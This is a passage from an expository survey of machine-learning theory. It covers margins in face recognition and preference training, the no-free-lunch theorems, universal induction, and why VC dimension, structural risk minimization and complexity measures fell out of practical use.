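Engineers also build margins into the loss directly, usually without reference to any bound. The standard example is face recognition, where a system trains on photographs of known people but must later compare faces it has never seen, so it needs wide gaps between people as well as correct answers. ArcFace, which Deng, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2018, represents each face and each known person by a vector of length 1. The score for a person is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and fixing the lengths removes the problem of scale. During training, ArcFace adds a penalty, typically 0.5 radians, to the angle for the correct person. Suppose a face is 1.0 radian from the right person and 1.2 from someone else. Without the penalty, the scores are 0.54 and 0.36, so the right person already ranks first. With it, the right person's score drops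 to 0.07, so training continues to pull the face towards that person.

Methods that train language models on human preferences use margins in a similar way. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. It applies the logistic loss to how much more the model has shifted towards the preferred answer than towards the other, relative to a reference model. This difference is a margin. The behaviour that Soudry and colleagues analysed is a hazard here, because if the model can satisfy every preference in the data, larger margins keep lowering the loss without limit on their size. Azar and colleagues responded in 2023 with a squared loss that has a fixed target for the margin.

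SimPO, a 2024 method by Meng, Xia and Chen, drops the reference model. It compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token, so that length does not distort the comparison, and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a target margin. Meng and colleagues found that a larger target made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly. But as the target grew, the quality of the answers the model wrote improved at first and then declined, so they treated the target as a setting to tune.

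## The no-free-lunch theorems

Every inductive bias helps on some problems and hurts on others. A preference for wide margins, for example, helps only on data that allow them. Two theorems called "no free lunch" formalize this. David Wolpert's 1996 theorem concerns a learner's average performance over all possible problems, while the theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook concerns the worst problem for each learner.

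### The average over all problems

In Mitchell's example of eight possible animals, a learner that has seen five must still label the other three, which have eight possible labellings. Suppose it predicts "cat, cat, not a cat". Each prediction is right under four of the eight labellings, so the learner gets an average of 1.5 out of three right, no better than tossing a coin. Any other set of predictions has the same average for the same reason.

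The general proof uses the same count. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state it in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* for n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs the learner has seen. There are k^(n−m) labelling rules that fit the training data. For any unseen input, each label is correct under k^(n−m−1) of these rules, so the learner's answer is right under 1/k of them, however the learner chose it. Averaging over the unseen inputs and all possible training labels does not change this fraction. With two labels, every learner therefore has an average error of one half on unseen inputs.

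Adapting predictions to earlier results does not help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

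The theorem counts only errors on unseen inputs, and whether it holds depends on the loss function. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error, learners no longer all perform equally on average, because one that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25, while one that predicts only 0 or 1 has an average loss of 0.5.

### A hard problem for every learner

The textbook theorem does not average over problems. Suppose a learner receives m examples and there are at least 2m possible inputs. Then for some data distribution and labelling rule, this learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although another learner would get every label right. The proof, which Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, sets out in full, goes roughly like this:

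1. Choose 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and label each one by tossing a coin.
2. The training set covers at most half of these inputs. On the rest, the learner is wrong half the time on average. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.
3. If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, at least one labelling must have an expected error of 1/4 or more. Keep that one. A learner that always outputs this labelling makes no errors.
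4. If the error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 · 1 + 6/7 · 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts step 3.

Photographs easily meet the condition on the number of inputs. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures, and no dataset will ever contain half of them.

Sutherland proves the theorem for any hypothesis class with a VC dimension of at least 2m, where m is the sample size, and shows that the hard rule can be chosen from the class itself. This is why no class with infinite VC dimension is PAC learnable. The hard problem can depend on the learner and the sample size, so the theorem does not imply that any one problem stays hard for a learner however much data it gets.

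### Why these results do not become vacuous

Upper bounds on error become useless for large networks because they grow with the hypothesis class until they exceed 100%. The textbook no-free-lunch theorem gives a lower bound on error of 1/8, which does not depend on the class. A richer class only extends the range of sample sizes to which the theorem applies. Wolpert's theorem is an exact equality, so it cannot be loose.

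A lower bound can still be weak. Sutherland proves that when the number of samples m exceeds half the VC dimension d, some distribution gives the learner an error above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1%. For flat boundaries between pictures, with d = 3,073 and 50,000 photographs, this bound is 0.19%. It excludes very little, though more than the upper bound of 4.7 for the small cat classifier, which excluded nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

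The theorems can be irrelevant in practice, however, because nobody may ever need to learn the hard labelling in the proof. Knowing something about the inputs can also remove the obstacle. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers inputs that concentrate on a small part of the domain, as measured by their Rényi entropy. Roughly the exponential of this entropy is then enough examples for learning, which may be far fewer than the number of possible inputs. The paper notes that the original theorem doesn't hold in this case, because its proof uses evenly spread inputs. It also proves a new no-free-lunch theorem for concentrated inputs, so learning still requires assumptions, but at a smaller scale.

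### What the designer has to supply

Both theorems rule out a learner that needs no assumptions. Neither implies that all learners do equally well on the problems people actually have.

In his 2024 lecture *Understanding Machine Learning*, Ben-David uses rats to illustrate why learning needs assumptions. Rats that fall ill after eating poisoned bait quickly learn to avoid its taste and smell, even though the sickness comes hours later. When experimenters marked the bait with a sound instead, the rats never learned to connect the sound with the sickness. Paying attention to sounds, light, temperature and the time of day as well would not help a rat, because every meal would then be unusual in some respect and the rat could not tell what had made it sick.

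Learning theory supports using a small hypothesis class but does not specify which one. Sutherland shows why the VC dimension cannot determine which class to use. Reversing every classifier's answers on the same arbitrary set of pictures leaves the VC dimension of the class unchanged, however strange the new classifiers look.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a numerical example, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner sees that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0. The rules f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit the data equally well, but the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Class size alone doesn't justify choosing the first rule. There are 361 straight lines and 130,321 cubics, but the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² also form a class of 361, which contains the second rule. A bound based on class size is the same for both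 classes of 361, so the preference for straight lines must come from something other than the bound.

### The dispute over the uniform average

Wolpert's theorem gives every labelling equal weight. In 1995, Rao and colleagues objected that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there. In his 1996 paper, Wolpert answered such objections by arguing that anyone who prefers another distribution must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform distribution needs justification just as much, and that Wolpert never gave one. They keep a weaker claim that requires no distribution over problems. For every learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

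In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool and says that the theorems are not an argument for believing in it. A learner's expected performance depends on how well the learner matches the world. It is the sum, over all possible problems, of each problem's probability multiplied by the learner's performance on that problem. Unequal probabilities could favour any learner, so showing that they are unequal is not enough to choose one.

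His main example is anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate with the worst score on held-out data. On average over all problems, it does as well as cross-validation. To see this with the three unseen animals, suppose the candidates are the rules "all cats" and "no cats", and the learner checks one of the animals at random. Cross-validation keeps the rule that was right about that animal, and anti-cross-validation keeps the other. The table gives the average number of right answers on the remaining two animals.

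| Cats among the three | Number of labellings | Cross-validation | Anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One or two | 6 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Average over all eight | | 1 | 1 |

Anti-cross-validation does better under six of the eight labellings, but by a smaller margin than cross-validation does under the other two. With N animals and one check, it does better only if the numbers of cats and non-cats differ by less than √N, and its average advantage is never more than one right answer. With 10,000 animals, cross-validation can get 9,999 more right answers. The two methods' averages over all labellings are equal only because nearly balanced labellings are so common.

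Wolpert speculates that such lopsided comparisons might one day justify cross-validation. In this example they give a good reason to use it, since it risks losing one correct answer for a possible gain of thousands. The theorem is also consistent with the guarantee for held-out evaluation. If labels were random, a large held-out set would correctly show that every fixed model is correct about half the time.

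### Simple data and simple networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) make the best-known attempt to dismiss the theorems. They argue that real data are simple and that neural networks tend toward simple solutions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Simple data almost never occur under a uniform distribution. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string is below one in a million.

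Another no-free-lunch theorem follows from the fact that random labels can't be compressed. A classifier that predicts labels well can compress them, because one can store the classifier and its corrections instead of the labels. If the labels are random, the classifier must be about as long as the space it saves, or longer. For example, recording random "cat" or "not cat" labels for 50,000 photographs takes 50,000 bits, and a 10,000-bit classifier can save only about 10,000 of them.

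By contrast, trained networks compressed the real labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tried. In another test, they turned tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures, with one pixel for each column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for images whose neighbouring pixels are related. That assumption didn't suit the tables, but the networks still predicted well. An Occam bound came close to the measured test error, so a preference for short descriptions can account for most of the networks' success.

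They also tested language models on number sequences generated by formulas that use addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest formula that produces it. With 30 number tokens per sequence, the probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

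GPT-3 may have learned this preference from human text, so tests on untrained networks are stronger evidence. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from GPT-2 models with random weights, which were simpler on average than uniformly random sequences. However, a related test with ten binary symbols measured complexity only by the length of the repeating unit, which captures a rather narrow kind of simplicity.

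Goldblum and colleagues also question the common belief that people must choose a suitable learner for each problem. They calculate that if cross-validation chose among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, its estimate of the chosen model's error would be off by less than 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. (The finite-class bound actually gives 2.4.) They also combined GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network that did better on CIFAR, with a larger transformer that did better on ImageNet. They used a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless the transformer was needed to fit the data, and the combination did well on both datasets.

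The calculation about 100 million models does not cover models designed in response to earlier scores. It also guarantees only that the winner's score is accurate, so all 100 million models could still be bad at the task.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about inductive bias. Their experiments are good evidence that one bias suits many real datasets, but this does not contradict the theorems. Wolpert had already answered a similar argument in Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), which proposed a universal bias towards compressible data. He argued that such work assumes a prior that favours short programs and then finds that some learners do better under it, which is consistent with the theorems.

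### The problem of induction

Ebtekar and colleagues accept most of what Goldblum and colleagues found, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Any answer that relies on past success assumes that future problems will resemble past ones. David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century. The sun has risen every day so far, but it does not follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. The past success of similar inferences supports this one only if we already trust such inferences.

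Ebtekar and colleagues derive Hume's point as a corollary. Suppose a learner has completely solved m problems and wants to predict the next one. If each problem counts as a single example, the counting argument applies again, and every possible function is the next problem equally often. Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the argument to evolution, imagining creatures that each compute a fixed function and survive a day only if they answer that day's question correctly. If the original population contained every function equally often, the survivors of three days would do no better than chance on the fourth.

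Sutherland was less concerned in lecture notes two years earlier, noting that the world is not uniformly random and that experience shows which hypothesis classes tend to work. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Experience is a good guide for an engineer choosing a network, but it cannot justify learning from experience in the first place. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the theorems don't apply under reasonable assumptions, but argues that choosing those assumptions raises the same problem.

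### Universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues think algorithmic information theory, the study of program length and compressibility, offers the only known answer. They build on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program of b bits a weight of about 2^−b, like the prior in the Occam bound. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, the average's total loss exceeds that of any b-bit program by at most about b bits, whatever the data are. For a 1,000-bit program and a million yes-or-no predictions, the difference is at most about 0.001 bits per prediction. On random data, every program does badly and so does the average, as the theorems require.

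A specialized program may be very long in one programming language and short in another. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let every program access all the information the learner already has, such as software libraries and stored data. They prove that a predictor can then beat the average substantially only if its code contains extra information about the data it has to predict. For example, its code could contain next year's sports results, but nobody can write such a program. Universal induction may still predict badly, but no realistic alternative would do much better.

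No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain why no computable method can take its place. The argument is a no-free-lunch result that does not average over problems. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, but a program that runs the same construction predicts it perfectly.

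Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction can serve as an ideal for real systems to approximate. With a suitable choice of universal computer and time limit, any computable method counts as an approximation. Advice to get closer to the ideal then means little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible.

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that the ideal is incomputable but cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg's objection is strongest against this claim of approximation, which explains little unless someone first specifies the computer and the limits. The objection does not refute the regret theorem, which clarifies what an ideal learner could achieve. But a real network is a computable learner, and researchers still have to find out which problems its bias suits.

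### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald look for a justification of learning algorithms that does not require a universal learner. They distinguish data-only algorithms, which turn data into predictions, from model-dependent algorithms, which also need a hypothesis class or a prior as input. Picking the hypothesis with the lowest training error is model-dependent because the method is undefined without a class to search, and Bayesian learning needs a prior.

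Learning theory can justify a learning algorithm relative to the class of models it chooses from. Where uniform convergence holds, the model with the lowest training error is nearly the best in the class, while the model with the highest has no such guarantee. Learning theory can therefore give reasons to prefer one method to another without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems.

The user still has to justify the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this can lead to an endless regress, in which every assumption rests on an earlier inference with assumptions of its own. Their defence draws on philosophers such as Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference needs some assumption, but that Hume was wrong to conclude from this that all inferences need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A doctor who predicts the course of a disease relies on assumptions about that disease,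 which other doctors can examine. This does not defeat a determined sceptic, but it gives researchers specific assumptions they can usefully argue about.

### One method for many tasks

The theorems show only that for each learner there is some possible problem on which it does poorly, and that problem may never come up. They don't imply that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, though people often draw that conclusion. In practice, transformers have replaced many specialized systems for images, text and other data.

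Hoogland's *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* explains that neural networks can approximate practically any function, but working out how many parameters they need requires assumptions about the functions. With suitable assumptions, it argues, "there is such a thing as a cheap lunch". *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) suggests that such assumptions can come from physics. Physical processes often have symmetries, act locally and combine simple parts, and approximating functions with these properties can take exponentially fewer parameters than approximating arbitrary ones.

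The theorems also come up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses them to argue that no system can be a general learner independently of the tasks it faces. This is correct, but it doesn't limit what AI can do in the actual world. *what are the no free lunch theorems*, an explainer from AISafety.info, argues that humans have exploited the universe's structure despite the theorems, and that exceeding human abilities does not require the kind of generality they rule out. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* calls the real universe a special case, far more ordered than a typical possible one.

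The theorems are now of very little use as a guide to design. They would be just as true if specialized learners had beaten transformers, and an engineer can't use them to choose a bias. They are more useful as a reason to ask what a seemingly general method leaves out. For example, Goldblum and colleagues point out that a standard transformer uses a limited amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. Ebtekar and colleagues note that letting a transformer write out intermediate steps brings it closer to a general-purpose computer. It can then use a wider range of simple rules, but it still needs a bias to choose among them.

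## Concepts that practice dropped

Researchers still cite the no-free-lunch theorems, though nobody computes anything with them. Learning theory also produced numbers and procedures for practical decisions, but people who train deep networks have largely abandoned three of them: the VC dimension as a measure of capacity, structural risk minimization for choosing a model, and the search for one complexity number that predicts generalization.

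### VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. It still determines which classes are PAC learnable and roughly how many examples are needed for the hardest distribution, and no experiment on deep networks has changed that.

Theorists know the VC dimension of neural networks fairly precisely. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights in L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W.

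The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the digits of n of its weights, with m binary digits in each. An input specifies one weight and one digit position, and the layers strip off digits until they reach that position. With the right digits, the network can produce any labelling of the mn inputs. The simplest version needs n + 32m + 2 weights, so with n = 3,200 and m = 100, a network with 6,402 weights shatters 320,000 points. Training on photographs is very unlikely to produce such a network, but the VC dimension depends on every function the class can express.

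VC dimension is of little use to an engineer. It depends only on the network's design, so it is the same for every learning rate, batch size and optimizer. It also tends to rank designs in the wrong order. In the large study by Jiang and colleagues, the rank correlation between VC dimension and generalization gap was −0.91 when only depth varied and −0.17 when only width varied, on a scale from −1 to 1. Deeper networks had a higher VC dimension but a smaller gap. Parameter count gave the same two correlations.

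### Structural risk minimization

Vapnik's structural risk minimization was meant to turn the bounds into a method for choosing models. A class rich enough for every problem is too large for picking the model with the lowest training error, so the user starts with a sequence of smaller classes, as *Model Selection and Error Estimation* explains. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before seeing the data, arrange the classes so that each contains the one before it, with VC dimensions h₁ < h₂ < h₃ and so on.
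2. Find the model with the lowest training error in each class.
3. Add a penalty for the size of the class.
4. Keep the model with the lowest total.

*An Evaluation of Support Vector Machines as a Pattern Recognition Tool* (2014) gives the penalty in Vapnik's form, which has better constants than the 1971 inequality:

√( (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

The table applies it to 50,000 photographs and four classes, with an accepted risk of 5% divided equally among the classes. The training errors are invented.

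| VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The procedure picks the class with VC dimension 100. It would do so even if the best model in the next class made no training errors, because that class's penalty alone exceeds 0.33. The procedure would never select that model, even though its test error might be 13%.

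For deep networks, structural risk minimization stops depending on the data. The finite-class bound gives a penalty of 4.7 for the cat classifier with 100,000 parameters and 6.7 for one with 200,000. Training error can fall by at most 1, which is less than the increase of 2 in the penalty, so the procedure rejects the larger network before anyone has trained either of them.

A validation set avoids this problem. With 95% confidence, 5,000 held-out photographs give estimates of all four models' errors to within 2.3 percentage points, whatever the models' VC dimensions.

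The weakness of penalty-based methods was known before deep learning. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, called them "fundamentally handicapped". They found two types of problem such that every penalty-based method has a large error on at least one, while cross-validation does well on both. This may be because a penalty-based method uses only the training errors and the sizes of the classes, so it makes the same choice for two problems that produce the same training errors but need different classes. Cross-validation can distinguish such problems because it also uses held-out examples.

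*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) calls structural risk minimization a cornerstone of learning theory but says that practitioners rarely use it and that validation is often preferable. Practitioners still use penalties such as weight decay, but they tune the penalty's strength on held-out data.

### Forty measures on thousands of networks

A bound that is far too high could still rank networks correctly, and an engineer could then use it to choose between them. Jiang and colleagues tested this for more than 40 measures. Their main experiment used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each, including dropout, weight decay and the choice of optimizer. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01 so that differences in training loss would not help predict the generalization gap.

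Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, the measure gets +1 if it puts them in the same order as their generalization gaps and −1 if it doesn't, and τ is the average. A measure can get a good τ just by tracking one influential setting. For example, one that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.36. So they also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings to get a second score, Ψ. The depth measure's Ψ is only 0.11.

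| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus noise of 5 points | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

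Sharpness is how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. Jiang and colleagues got their best measure by changing each weight in proportion to its size and finding the largest change that kept training error at or below 10%. This measure is part of a generalization bound, but by itself it predicted the gap between training and test error better than the full bound did.

The last two rows give an idea of how good these scores are. If a network's test error is 20%, an estimate from 64 held-out photographs has a standard deviation of 5 points, and one from 400 has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best measure was only slightly better than 64 held-out photographs by τ, and slightly better than 400 by Ψ. This is impressive for a measure that uses no held-out data, but most developers can spare 400 examples.

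### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averaging a measure's results hides its failures. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. Each comparison changed one setting, such as the number of layers from two to three, and used ten networks with different random seeds for each value. This gave 100 pairs per comparison and about 1.6 million rankings in all. They left out comparisons whose difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from noise, and scored each measure by its worst remaining comparison.

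Every measure got the direction wrong every time in at least one kind of comparison. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some norm-based bounds rose as data was added, as Nagarajan and Kolter had also found. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a clear difference. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10.

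This standard is severe, because a measure that fails one of thousands of comparisons could still be useful to an engineer. It is more reasonable for theories meant to explain generalization, and Dziugaite and colleagues intended it for those.

A competition in the same year produced better predictions with different methods. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited entrants to predict generalization from trained networks and their training data alone. According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the winners combined a measure of how well the hidden layers cluster the data with the network's accuracy on blends of training images. The runners-up tested how well networks performed on altered training images. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained an image generator on the training data and used its pictures as a test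 set. Accuracy on these pictures predicted generalization very well. These methods all test the network on new examples made from the training data, so they are closer to held-out evaluation than to a measure of complexity.

### Norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes since then

Weight norms have a basic defect as measures of generalization, because a network's weights can change without changing its outputs. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs the same. The path norm avoids this problem by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output, then combining the products.

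Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the path norm very sensitive to how a network is trained. They trained a ResNet-50 on increasingly large sets of clothing images. With SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as data were added. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a tenth of that rate, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error barely differed between the three set-ups.

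Sharpness was a worse predictor of generalization for larger models. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used a measure of sharpness that doesn't change when layers are rescaled. Across 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. Across 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Among small ResNets on CIFAR-10, sharpness predicted test error within groups that used the same data augmentation, but not across groups. It mostly tracked the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalization.

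Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple linear network in which average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. Which one to measure depends on the data, since average sharpness is a good guide when the true rule uses few features and worst-case sharpness is more suitable when it uses many.

PAC-Bayes measures are more stable, but Zhang and Louis found that a leading one gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. A different PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three correctly and was close to the actual errors. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, much like the share of weight settings in Madhow and Wang's theorem. But by design it doesn't account for the optimizer, so it can't help anyone choose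 one. Zhang and Louis also estimate it with an approximation that leaves out feature learning.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that the mistake was to insist on a single number. They keep sharpness and complexity separate, compare two networks only when one is lower on both, and count how often that network has the larger generalization gap. For ResNets without batch normalization (which rescales activations), this happened in 49.5% of cases when they measured complexity by the norm of the weights and sharpness by infinitesimal changes to the weights. The rate fell to 3.4% when they measured sharpness with larger changes. When they pooled networks with different designs and optimizers, the rate was 27.0% using the norm of the weights and 6.6% using the size of the network's outputs, which depends only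 on the function it computes.

These are the most encouraging recent results for such measures, but the error rate leaves out every pair on which the two numbers disagree. The gap is also a difference in loss, and large outputs increase the loss from each wrong answer, so part of the success may be automatic. For a wide ResNet without batch normalization, all 16 combinations had error rates of at least 27%.

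There is also a theoretical limit, proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023). When the training set has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension, no formula based only on the class, the training data and the trained model can reliably estimate test error to within about 12 points for every algorithm and distribution. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the hard cases may never arise in practice. A formula could still work for photographs and SGD, but it would need assumptions about them. The VC dimension remains useful here because it determines when the limit applies.

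### What the dropped concepts lacked

Computing time does not explain why practitioners dropped VC dimension, norms and sharpness. Estimating a network's VC dimension from its design takes seconds, and computing a norm takes one pass over the weights. Sharpness takes longer because it requires testing many altered copies of the network, but it was the best predictor of generalization in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

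Whether a concept depends on the trained model explains more about which concepts practice dropped. The VC dimension and the penalty in structural risk minimization depend only on the model class, so they could not account for the results of the random-label experiment. Norms and sharpness depend on the trained weights, but they also proved unreliable, partly because they respond to changes in the weights that hardly affect the network's outputs.

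All three concepts were supposed to tell a practitioner which model would have the lower test error, but a few hundred held-out examples usually show that more accurately. This is the clearest difference between them and the concepts that lasted. Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems help people think about which model to try before there is anything to test, so held-out data is less of a substitute for them. People use held-out data to diagnose overfitting. This explanation comes with hindsight and rests on only a few cases. Margins fit it well, though, since engineers rarely use them to predict test error but do build them into training objectives.

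Weight decay penalizes the norm of the weights, and sharpness-aware minimization searches for weights where small changes increase the loss only slightly. Cheng and colleagues point out that a quantity can be useful as a penalty without predicting which of many trained networks will generalize best.

Theorists have reason to keep searching because a held-out score does not explain anything. Dziugaite and colleagues call a test-set bound "essentially silent" as a theory. It bounds the error of one network on one distribution but gives no reason to expect the same error from the next network.

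## Whether the lasting value was vocabulary or guarantees

If a few hundred held-out examples are usually enough to choose between trained networks, learning theory must be useful for something other than predicting test error. A common view is that its lasting contribution was its vocabulary rather than its guarantees. The table compares the five concepts that lasted with the three that practitioners stopped using.

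| Concept | Theorem attached to it | Did its number hold for deep networks? | Measurement without the theorem | Decisions it informs now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out evaluation | Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model | Yes, if the test data had no influence on the model | Average error on the held-out examples | Which model to use |
| Overfitting | Uniform convergence bounds on the gap | Mostly vacuous | Training error compared with held-out error | When to stop, how strongly to penalize |
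| Inductive bias | Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds | Mainly for compressed networks | Change the design and retrain | Architecture, optimizer, pretraining data |
| Margins | Novikoff's mistake bound, normalized margin bounds | No | Correct output minus the next largest | Loss functions for faces and preferences |
| No free lunch | Wolpert's equality, the textbook lower bound | Yes, but the hard problems may never arise | None | Which assumptions to look for in a "general" method |
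| VC dimension | Uniform convergence for classes of finite dimension | No | Estimate from the network's design | Almost none outside theory |
| Structural risk minimization | Training error plus a penalty from the bound | No | A validation set replaces it | None for deep networks |
| One complexity number | Bounds from norms or sharpness | Rarely, and many rankings were wrong | Compute from the weights | Penalties, but not choices between networks |

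At least one guarantee has lasted along with the vocabulary. Developers rely on Hoeffding's inequality, or something close to it, whenever they attach a margin of error to a test score, and it works for networks of any size. Overfitting, inductive bias and margins better support the view that the lasting value was vocabulary, because people use all three concepts even though the bounds attached to them are mostly too loose to help.

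### Bousquet's three uses of a bound

Theorists knew about vacuous bounds well before deep learning. In his summer-school slides, *Remarks on Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet (2003) told students that most theoretical bounds were useless because their values were far above 1. He then graded three ways of using a bound and warned that the grades were his personal opinion.

Bousquet called using the value of a bound to estimate the error "hopeless", because errors behave in complicated ways, the proof techniques are sharp only for very large samples, and tighter bounds become unreadable. Using a bound for model selection is less demanding, since the value can be wrong as long as the bound is lowest for the right model. He still saw "little hope" for this and recommended cross-validation for both purposes. The third use, which he called "very reasonable", is to design an algorithm around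 a quantity that appears in the bound, such as the margin.

Even the third use needs care. Bousquet accepted that one can try maximizing the margin because large margins go with low error, but he rejected the argument that one *should* maximize it because classifiers with large margins form a class of low VC dimension. The same reasoning would justify almost anything, even pulling a network's weights towards a list of telephone numbers during training. The networks with weights within distance 1 of the list are a subset of those within distance 2, so their VC dimension is no larger.

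A commenter on *The State of Tight Bounds*, a blog post by the machine-learning researcher John Langford, made a similar point with an even simpler bound. An error rate is at most 1 + θ² for any value of the parameter θ, but that is no reason to set θ to zero. Langford replied that the bounds he had in mind never exceed 1, but admitted that researchers did not fully understand which bounds were sensible to minimize. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether a quantity suggested by theory is worth optimizing.

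Bousquet's grades have held up well. "Hopeless" now looks slightly too strong, since researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds for compressed networks, though held-out data still gives tighter estimates. On model selection, Barak's *ML Theory with bad drawings* (2021) expresses the usual hope that algorithms with better bounds will at least perform better. Jiang and colleagues had already found that several bounds were better for networks that performed worse. Margins in face recognition and preference training are examples of the third use.

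### Crude theory and wrong theory

Langford, in *Use of Learning Theory*, reached a similar conclusion from designing algorithms. He found theory most useful in its "crudest forms", for decisions made before training, such as whether the problem is a learning problem at all, whether the learner has to explore, and how flexible a model the data can support. He advised using a flexible nonlinear model when there are many examples and few features, and a linear one when there are many features and little data. Theory helped by roughly quantifying "many" and "few".

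Some of this advice has dated because the available algorithms and computers changed, though the theory Langford drew on did not. He observed that the most scalable algorithms "so far" for very large datasets were linear, whereas developers now train neural networks on the largest datasets.

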